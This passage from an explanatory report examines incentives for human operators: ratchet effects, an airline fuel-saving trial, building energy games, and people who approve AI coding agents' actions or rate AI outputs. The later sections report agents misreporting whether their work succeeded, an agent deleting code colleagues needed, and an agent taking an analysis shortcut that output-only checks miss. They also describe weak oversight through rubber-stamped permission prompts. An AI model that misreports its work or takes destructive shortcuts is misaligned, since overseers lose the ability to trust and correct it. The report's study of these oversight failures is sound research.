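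Now suppose the operator responds to the first reward by moving only to 23.25, which sacrifices about 0.19 in the first season. The planner concludes that a reward of 1 moves the operator only 0.75 degrees, and offers 4 to reach 21. If the operator then chooses 21, as the planner expects, they receive 12 a season and still bear discomfort worth 3. Their net gain in every later season is therefore 9 instead of 3, and the planner sees nothing inconsistent with its estimate.

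Economists call this the ratchet effect. People hold back because they would get worse terms later if they showed what they can easily do. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) cites a 1985 analysis by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole of how the effect bears on a planner with incomplete information. The ratchet effect is the main objection to adaptive incentives, and neither algorithm above deals with it. The people in Ratliff and Fiez's model respond to the current payment, and those in Zhang and colleagues' model look ahead only to the end of the season. The proofs for both algorithms apply best to large groups, in which no single response changes the payments much, or to people who will not return.

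The planner could promise not to use what it learns against the people who revealed it, but would later be tempted to break the promise. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that dealing with many people at once can make such a promise more credible. If the planner exploits those who have already revealed their preferences, everyone else stops revealing theirs, which gives the planner a reason to keep its promise. The best contracts in this model pay people for their information early.

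Another remedy is to base each operator's reward on other operators' responses. A building manager could try different rewards in ten rooms and use the results to set the rewards in the other ninety. Operators in those ninety rooms could not then raise their own rewards by holding back, but the manager could no longer tailor rewards to individuals.

### Budgets, fairness and imperfect choices

Doubling the change in an operator's behavior can quadruple the reward needed. In the heating example, the planner pays 1.5 to move the operator by 1.5 degrees and 6 to move them by 3 degrees. The planner could instead charge 2 for each degree above 21 and pay the operator a fixed 3 for taking part. The operator would still choose 21 and be no worse off than before, and the planner would pay half as much. However, the planner would have to know the operator's preferences to calculate the fixed payment,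 and anyone who found the change harder than average would lose out.

Keeping incentives small can allow outcomes the planner doesn't want. In another simulation by Ratliff and Fiez, large incentives left only one stable equilibrium, the one the planner wanted. Smaller incentives left an undesirable one as well, and where people started determined which of the two they reached.

Tailored payments can also be unfair. If one operator moves the setting 1.5 degrees for each unit of reward and another only 0.75, bringing both to 21 means paying the first 6 and the second 12. The more reluctant operator earns twice as much for the same setting, and colleagues who compare their pay will notice. The balanced budget in the work of Zhang and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that charges and rewards cancel out across the group, so some people can still pay for others.

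People may also not choose what is best for them, so economists developed behavioural and experimental approaches alongside the standard theory, as Chremos and Malikopoulos note. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) analyses people who learn by trial which actions have earned them more, instead of calculating the best response. For tasks that either succeed or fail, the planner profits most by paying a share of the results at first and then nothing. This likely works because people keep working for a while when effort has paid well in the past. The scheme can leave both sides better off than the best fixed contract, but it would be risky to use with staff who talk to each other.

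People who look ahead are harder to steer, even when the planner uses information instead of money. Sun and Nayyar (2025), in *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, study a planner who influences people by choosing what to tell them. Their procedure finds the planner's best strategy if people care only about the immediate reward. If people also consider later rewards, it finds a strategy that works but may not be the best.

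### Fuel use by airline captains

The best field evidence on steering skilled professionals comes from a trial that involved no AI. *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2018) reports the trial, which ran at Virgin Atlantic from February to September 2014 and included all 335 eligible captains. The captains received no extra pay because their strong union ruled out financial incentives.

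The trial measured three decisions that were up to the captains. Before take-off, they could recalculate the fuel needed for the aircraft's final weight. In the air, they could try to use no more fuel than the flight plan projected, for example by requesting a better altitude. After landing, they could taxi to the gate with at least one engine off.

All the captains knew that the airline had started monitoring these decisions. One randomly chosen group received nothing else, and a second received monthly reports on its own performance. A third also received personal targets, set 25 percentage points above each captain's earlier record and capped at 90% of flights. Captains in a fourth group also earned £10 for charity for every monthly target they met. The figures below the first row are changes in percentage points, and the last three rows show what each treatment added to the effect of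 monitoring.

| | Correct fuel load | Efficient flight | Engine off while taxiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flights before the trial | 42% | 31% | 34% |
| Change after monitoring began | +3.3 | +13.2 | +3.8 |
| Reports | slight | slight | +7.9 |
| Reports and targets | +2.5 (not significant) | +4.7 | +8.8 |
| Reports, targets and charity | +2.2 (not significant) | +3.7 | +9.6 |

Gosnell and colleagues estimate that the trial saved 7,769 tons of fuel, worth $6.1 million. Only 1,355 tons of this came from the randomized treatments. The other 83% is the estimated effect of monitoring. Every captain knew about the monitoring, so this estimate comes from comparing captains before and after it was announced. Existing trends can bias such a comparison. Captains were already switching off engines during taxiing more often before the trial, and allowing for this cut the estimated effect of monitoring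 on that behavior from 12.5 percentage points to 3.8. Efficient flight showed no such upward trend, so the evidence that monitoring improved it is stronger.

The case for personal targets is weaker than it appears from the table. The captains without targets, who clearly did worse than those with them, included the group that received no reports. Compared with reports alone, reports with targets raised each measure by between 1.5 and 2 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Compared with monitoring alone, reports saved about 150 kg of fuel per flight, and reports with targets saved 165 kg.

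The charity payments did not detectably increase the fuel savings, although captains in that group reported 6.5% higher job satisfaction than the monitored group, a borderline result. A captain could raise at most £240 in eight months and earned roughly $175,000 to $225,000 a year, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of a large reward.

In the six months after the trial, captains who had only been monitored still loaded fuel and flew more efficiently than they had before it. They may have formed new habits or thought the airline was still watching. Most of the extra gains from reports and targets faded, but captains who had received targets continued to switch off engines more often.

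The trial didn't test the ratchet effect, because the airline based the targets on flights that captains had made before they knew about the scheme. If it had reset the targets every year, a captain who improved from 34% to 60% would have seen the target rise from 59% to 85%. The next year, that captain might have been reluctant to improve further.

The 90% cap left captains some room to use private information, such as a reason to keep both engines running on an icy taxiway. NaviHealth's case managers had much less room to use what they knew, because their target was to stay within 1% of the program's projection. Virgin Atlantic reported no fuel-related safety incidents, but Gosnell and colleagues lacked the detailed safety data needed to detect smaller changes in risk-taking.

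### Energy games in buildings

Engineers have come closer to trying adaptive incentives on real people in offices and student housing. *Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency* (2014) describes a game in which office workers voted on the lighting level for about three months and won points according to how energy-efficient their votes were compared with their colleagues'. The researchers used the votes to estimate each person's preferences so that they could design better incentives in a leader-follower model.

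*A Robust Utility Learning Framework via Inverse Optimization* (2017), a later paper on an office lighting game, reports that the lights were at 90% of their maximum before the game and that the researchers also set a new, dimmer default level when it started. That change would have saved energy even if nobody had cared about the points, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much the incentives achieved.

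Das, Veeravalli and colleagues (2018) describe a larger game in *Segmentation Analysis in Human Centric Cyber-Physical Systems using Graphical Lasso*. It was open to 72 residents of student housing at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Sensors recorded the use of lights, fans and air conditioning. Students earned points for using less than their own baseline, and more points gave them a better chance of winning a prize in a lottery every two weeks.

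| Average daily use in minutes (autumn 2017) | Weekdays before | Weekdays during | Weekends before | Weekends during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling light | 418 | 394 | 412 | 258 |
| Desk light | 402 | 158 | 518 | 123 |
| Ceiling fan | 664 | 538 | 847 | 407 |

These drops are large, but the study had no comparison group. The game ran from September to December, when the weather, exams and weekends away could also have changed how much students used their rooms. Participation was also voluntary, so the students who joined may have been unusually willing to save energy.

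The scoring rule gave students a reason to manipulate their scores. The researchers calculated a new baseline each semester from about a month of use before the game began. A student who used a desk light for 200 minutes a day would score 50% against a baseline of 400 minutes, but 60% against one of 500. Anyone who had played in the autumn and expected another game in the spring could therefore gain by leaving the lights on beforehand. The rule also favoured students who had previously been wasteful, since those who already used little had less to cut.

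The Singapore project used machine learning mainly to study the players. Das and colleagues used it to sort patterns of behaviour by energy efficiency and to identify the factors associated with each. For example, the least efficient player they examined used the fan more in humid weather, while the most efficient did not. *A Deep Learning and Gamification Approach to Energy Conservation* (2018), a related paper, proposes using learned preferences to adjust the incentives as people's behaviour changes. In the game Das and colleagues report, a fixed formula awarded the points, and incentives that adapt to each student remained a goal for later work.

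## Do the same problems arise for people who supervise AI agents or rate AI outputs?

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to follow a long series of actions, usually on a task they gave it, whereas a judge with a risk score or a merchant with a sales forecast reviews one recommendation at a time. Programmers were the first to supervise agents in large numbers, with tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These agents read files, write code and run commands on the user's computer, and they can ask for permission before a step that might do damage. The user who answers is an operator, like the judge, but has less time for each decision and is often impatient for the work to be done.

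### More to check, and less reason to check it

The amount of work one person supervises has grown quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Among users with personal accounts, the share who assigned at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. At OpenAI, employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, more than one person could watch in full.

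The records are long even for small tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the two city names, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it to check the answer would take about half an hour.

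An operator who approves permission requests without reading them benefits at once, because the work finishes sooner. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business users who let an automatic check replace most permission requests ship about 25% more pull requests (proposals to add finished code to a project). Those users may have been more productive to begin with. But an employer who counts pull requests rewards people for getting through permission requests quickly, much as an insurer that counts closed files rewards people for closing them quickly.

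The harm from an agent's bad action may fall on someone other than the person supervising it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents inside the company, including one in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted versions of code from a remote server that colleagues may have needed. Security flaws do harm more slowly, to whoever later uses the software. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. When an agent wrote practically all the code, a scanning program found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the person and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the person wrote everything. The programmers chose how to work, so differences between their projects could explain part of the gap.

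The programmers who let an agent write the code still objected to its work after about 46% of their messages, the same rate as everyone else. They may have objected to faults that slowed them down, such as a feature that didn't work, and missed flaws that would cause problems only for other people.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 sessions, including an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, and identifies 16,118 episodes in which a user corrected an agent or complained about it. In 90.5% of the episodes, the harm was extra effort and lost trust rather than irreversible damage. This is only partly reassuring, because the method misses any harm the user didn't notice or had no reason to mention. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example whether it had succeeded. This share is growing, which is a problem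 for operators who read only the agent's closing summary.

### Approvals and interruptions

Developers can see what users do with permission requests. The table combines figures Anthropic has published about Claude Code. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

| What Claude Code users do | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve a permission request (earlier figure) | 93% |
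| Approve a permission request (August 2026) | 97% |
| Reject a plan that the agent proposes | 39% |
| Start a session with permission requests switched off | 25% of sessions |
| Have ever switched requests off, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Approve everything automatically: users with under 50 sessions | about 20% of sessions |
| Approve everything automatically: users with 750 sessions | over 40% of sessions |
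| Interrupt the agent: users with about 10 sessions | 5% of turns |
| Interrupt the agent: more experienced users | about 9% of turns |

The two approval rates come from separate reports and may cover different users, so they don't establish a rise. Nearly half of users had also written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similarly broad rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", a programming language that can do nearly anything on a computer. They attribute these rules to frustration with approval requests. In their illustration, an agent taking 10,000 actions would have interrupted users 720 times.

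The figures on experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which interprets them as users moving from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise anyway, because a user who sees every request can refuse a bad step when the agent asks, whereas someone who has switched the requests off can stop it only by interrupting. People who dislike working with agents presumably give up before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

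Many user interruptions of AI agents have little to do with catching dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

Human involvement is also lower on harder tasks. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This decline isn't necessarily due to carelessness, since nobody can practically approve every step of a task with thousands of steps.

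### Neglect or justified trust

An approval rate of 97%, like any low override rate, fits either explanation. Not reading the requests can even be sensible for the user. If reading a command properly takes ten seconds and one command in 5,000 would do harm, a user who reads them all spends about 14 hours reading for each harmful command. If the harm would take only two hours of the user's time, the user saves time by not reading, even if colleagues would lose 100 hours.

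Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they check more carefully when they benefit from checking, since a bad plan can waste hours of their own time. But plans are also partly a matter of taste, so users have more to disagree with.

An experiment offers stronger evidence of neglect. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own files and had less to lose than a programmer at work.

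The drop over the session may reflect fading attention. It may also be a sensible response to 50 harmless requests, or the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic published the experiment to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. OpenAI and the coding tool Cursor offer similar checks. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor claim in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, without giving figures, that people stop reading carefully after enough requests. All three companies therefore have an interest in showing that human approval works badly, but a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that this interest is unlikely to fully explain it.

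Distinguishing neglect from justified trust requires knowing which actions people skip. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is eight out of 1,000 actions. A user who reads only those eight and approves the other 992 without looking is supervising well. A user who reads eight actions at random could have the same approval rate, but has less than a 1% chance of seeing any particular irreversible one.

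A developer could test whether experienced users' trust is justified by planting harmful requests of varying severity in ordinary work. If it is, they should miss more of the trivial requests than new users do, but catch the severe ones at least as often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests less direct signs, such as whether users spend longer on complicated actions and ask for more information when the stakes rise. It also warns that tracking these signs is workplace surveillance, which managers could use in performance reviews. Users who expected that could learn to leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

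### Checking an agent's method in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology team that tests whether AI agents can do ordinary laboratory analysis. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its results fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a test of its output alone. But the team checked its steps and found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group.

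Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Some programming languages number a video's frames from zero and others from one. An agent that overlooks this attaches every label to the wrong frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible. Ryo, the lead researcher, first checked the results with simple plots. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot don't, something is wrong. This check catches large errors quickly, but it can miss labels that are off by one frame, because the lines can still alternate.

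In the first case, a bonus for correct results would have rewarded an operator who accepted the agent's shortcut. To reward sound work, the principal would have to ask how the result was reached, as in process accountability, and have someone who knows the field judge the answer. According to Passi and Singh, such supervision requires that people know the agent's limits, see what it does, have real control over it and can step in before the damage spreads.

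Several pressures worked against this. The team could prevent errors by giving the agent detailed instructions, but then they had to work out much of the method in advance, which defeats the purpose of delegating. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, while detailed ones made it more expensive to run. Passi and Singh also argue that the market rewards agents that finish smoothly over agents whose work people can inspect. An organisation may also put someone in Elish's moral crumple zone by naming them as responsible without giving them the time to review the work or the authority to stop it.

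The team's job was to find faults, and it had set aside time to do so. A biologist using the same agent to finish a paper would have had the right number and little reason to look further. The fieldwork covers too few cases to show how often such errors get through.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which Passi also co-wrote, points out that the person who approves an agent's actions usually also wants the result. It recommends assigning approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it and removing targets that reward output volume. A separate reviewer wouldn't share the user's impatience, but would know less about the task and would also need a reason to read carefully. Paying the reviewer for accuracy alone would lead back to incentive collapse.

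The paper argues more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents lose the skills and attention they need to do it. It is a position paper that relies on other research, much of it about older kinds of automation. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, it replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts. The stronger reply seems to be that agents are also changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

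### Raters paid by the item

Developers also pay people to rate AI outputs for use in training. A rater may see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Suppose each comparison pays 20 cents and nobody checks the ratings. A rater who takes a minute to read both answers earns $12 an hour, while one who skims them and chooses after ten seconds earns $72.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling text with an AI's help, aimed to pay $12 an hour and raised the payment if the task took longer than expected, so raters lost less money by taking their time. It recruited only people with approval ratings of at least 95%, who had a reputation to protect, and tested them with four questions on which earlier raters had agreed strongly. If each question had two possible answers, someone clicking at random would pass all four only one time in 16. But questions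 with obvious answers mainly test whether a person is reading at all, so a hurried rater can pass them and still be careless with difficult cases.

Discarding bad ratings protects the data but doesn't necessarily give raters more incentive to be careful. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 people to judge whether "they" was singular or plural. They had to discard the answers of 23 people because of inattention and poor quality, but still had to pay those people in full, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

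A shortcut that is harder to detect is to paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. This takes seconds and passes any test that the chatbot would pass, so catching these raters would require questions the chatbot gets wrong, like the sentinel tasks for operators who check an AI's answers. It is also difficult to measure how many raters do this, because a rating is often a single click, with no writing style that could reveal the chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed the research community about collecting data from people now that such tools exist.

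Another approach is to pay raters for agreeing with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers in advance. Suppose careful raters independently choose the better answer 80% of the time. Two of them agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons, while a rater who clicks at random agrees with a careful one in 50%. A rater therefore earns more by being careful if the other raters are careful. But two raters who always click the first answer agree every time and earn more than the careful pair.

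The principal can correct for this by subtracting how often the two raters' clicks match on different comparisons. Raters who always click the first answer then score 1 − 1 = 0, and the careful pair score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 if the better answer comes first half the time. The correction doesn't work against shortcuts that depend on the content. Two raters who always choose the longer answer, or who copy the same chatbot, agree on every comparison but match only half the time across different ones, so they score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50.

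Paying raters for agreement also penalizes those with considered but unusual opinions. Subjective tasks may have no single right answer, a problem that *The Consensus Trap* (2026) examines as the "illusion" of ground truth.

### How careless ratings reach the trained model

Developers commonly use the ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. They then train the main AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A standard formula gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

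1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose careful raters prefer A 90% of the time. The difference between the scores is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If 40% of the ratings are random clicks, A wins only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time, and the difference shrinks to about 1.0. The main system still learns to prefer A, but less strongly.

Shortcuts do more damage when raters share them. Suppose the better answer is the shorter one and careful raters choose it 80% of the time, but 40% of raters always choose the longer answer. The better answer wins only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of comparisons, so the reward model gives the worse one a higher score. Collecting more ratings from the same people wouldn't help, because the new ratings would contain the same error.

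Operators who supervise agents can have a similar effect if the developer treats their approval as a sign of success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve confident summaries and simplified plans, training then makes agents produce more of them, and users find it even easier to approve without thinking. The paper bases this argument on related research and doesn't measure the loop.

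### Which earlier findings carry over

The models of effort apply most directly here, because they assume only that checking takes effort and that errors are rare enough to make checking seem pointless. The low refusal rate in the tester experiment fits these models but doesn't show that incentives were the cause. The dangerous command was in effect a sentinel task, but testers got no bonus for catching it. Offering half of them $20 for catching it would have tested whether pay restores attention.

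Findings about blame are harder to apply to people who supervise agents. Jurors were more lenient towards doctors who had followed an AI's bad advice, but a programmer whose agent deletes a customer's data may get less sympathy, because the programmer chose to delegate the work. The evidence on lost skills is also indirect, because a programmer whose agent writes all the code gets much less practice than the doctors in the colonoscopy studies did.

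Planted errors are probably more practical for raters than for most other operators. If 5% of cases were tests, a claims reviewer would need about a year to see the number of tests required to judge an airport screener reliably. Someone who rated 500 pairs of outputs a day would see that many in 13 working days. A missed test would do no harm as long as the developer left it out of the training data.
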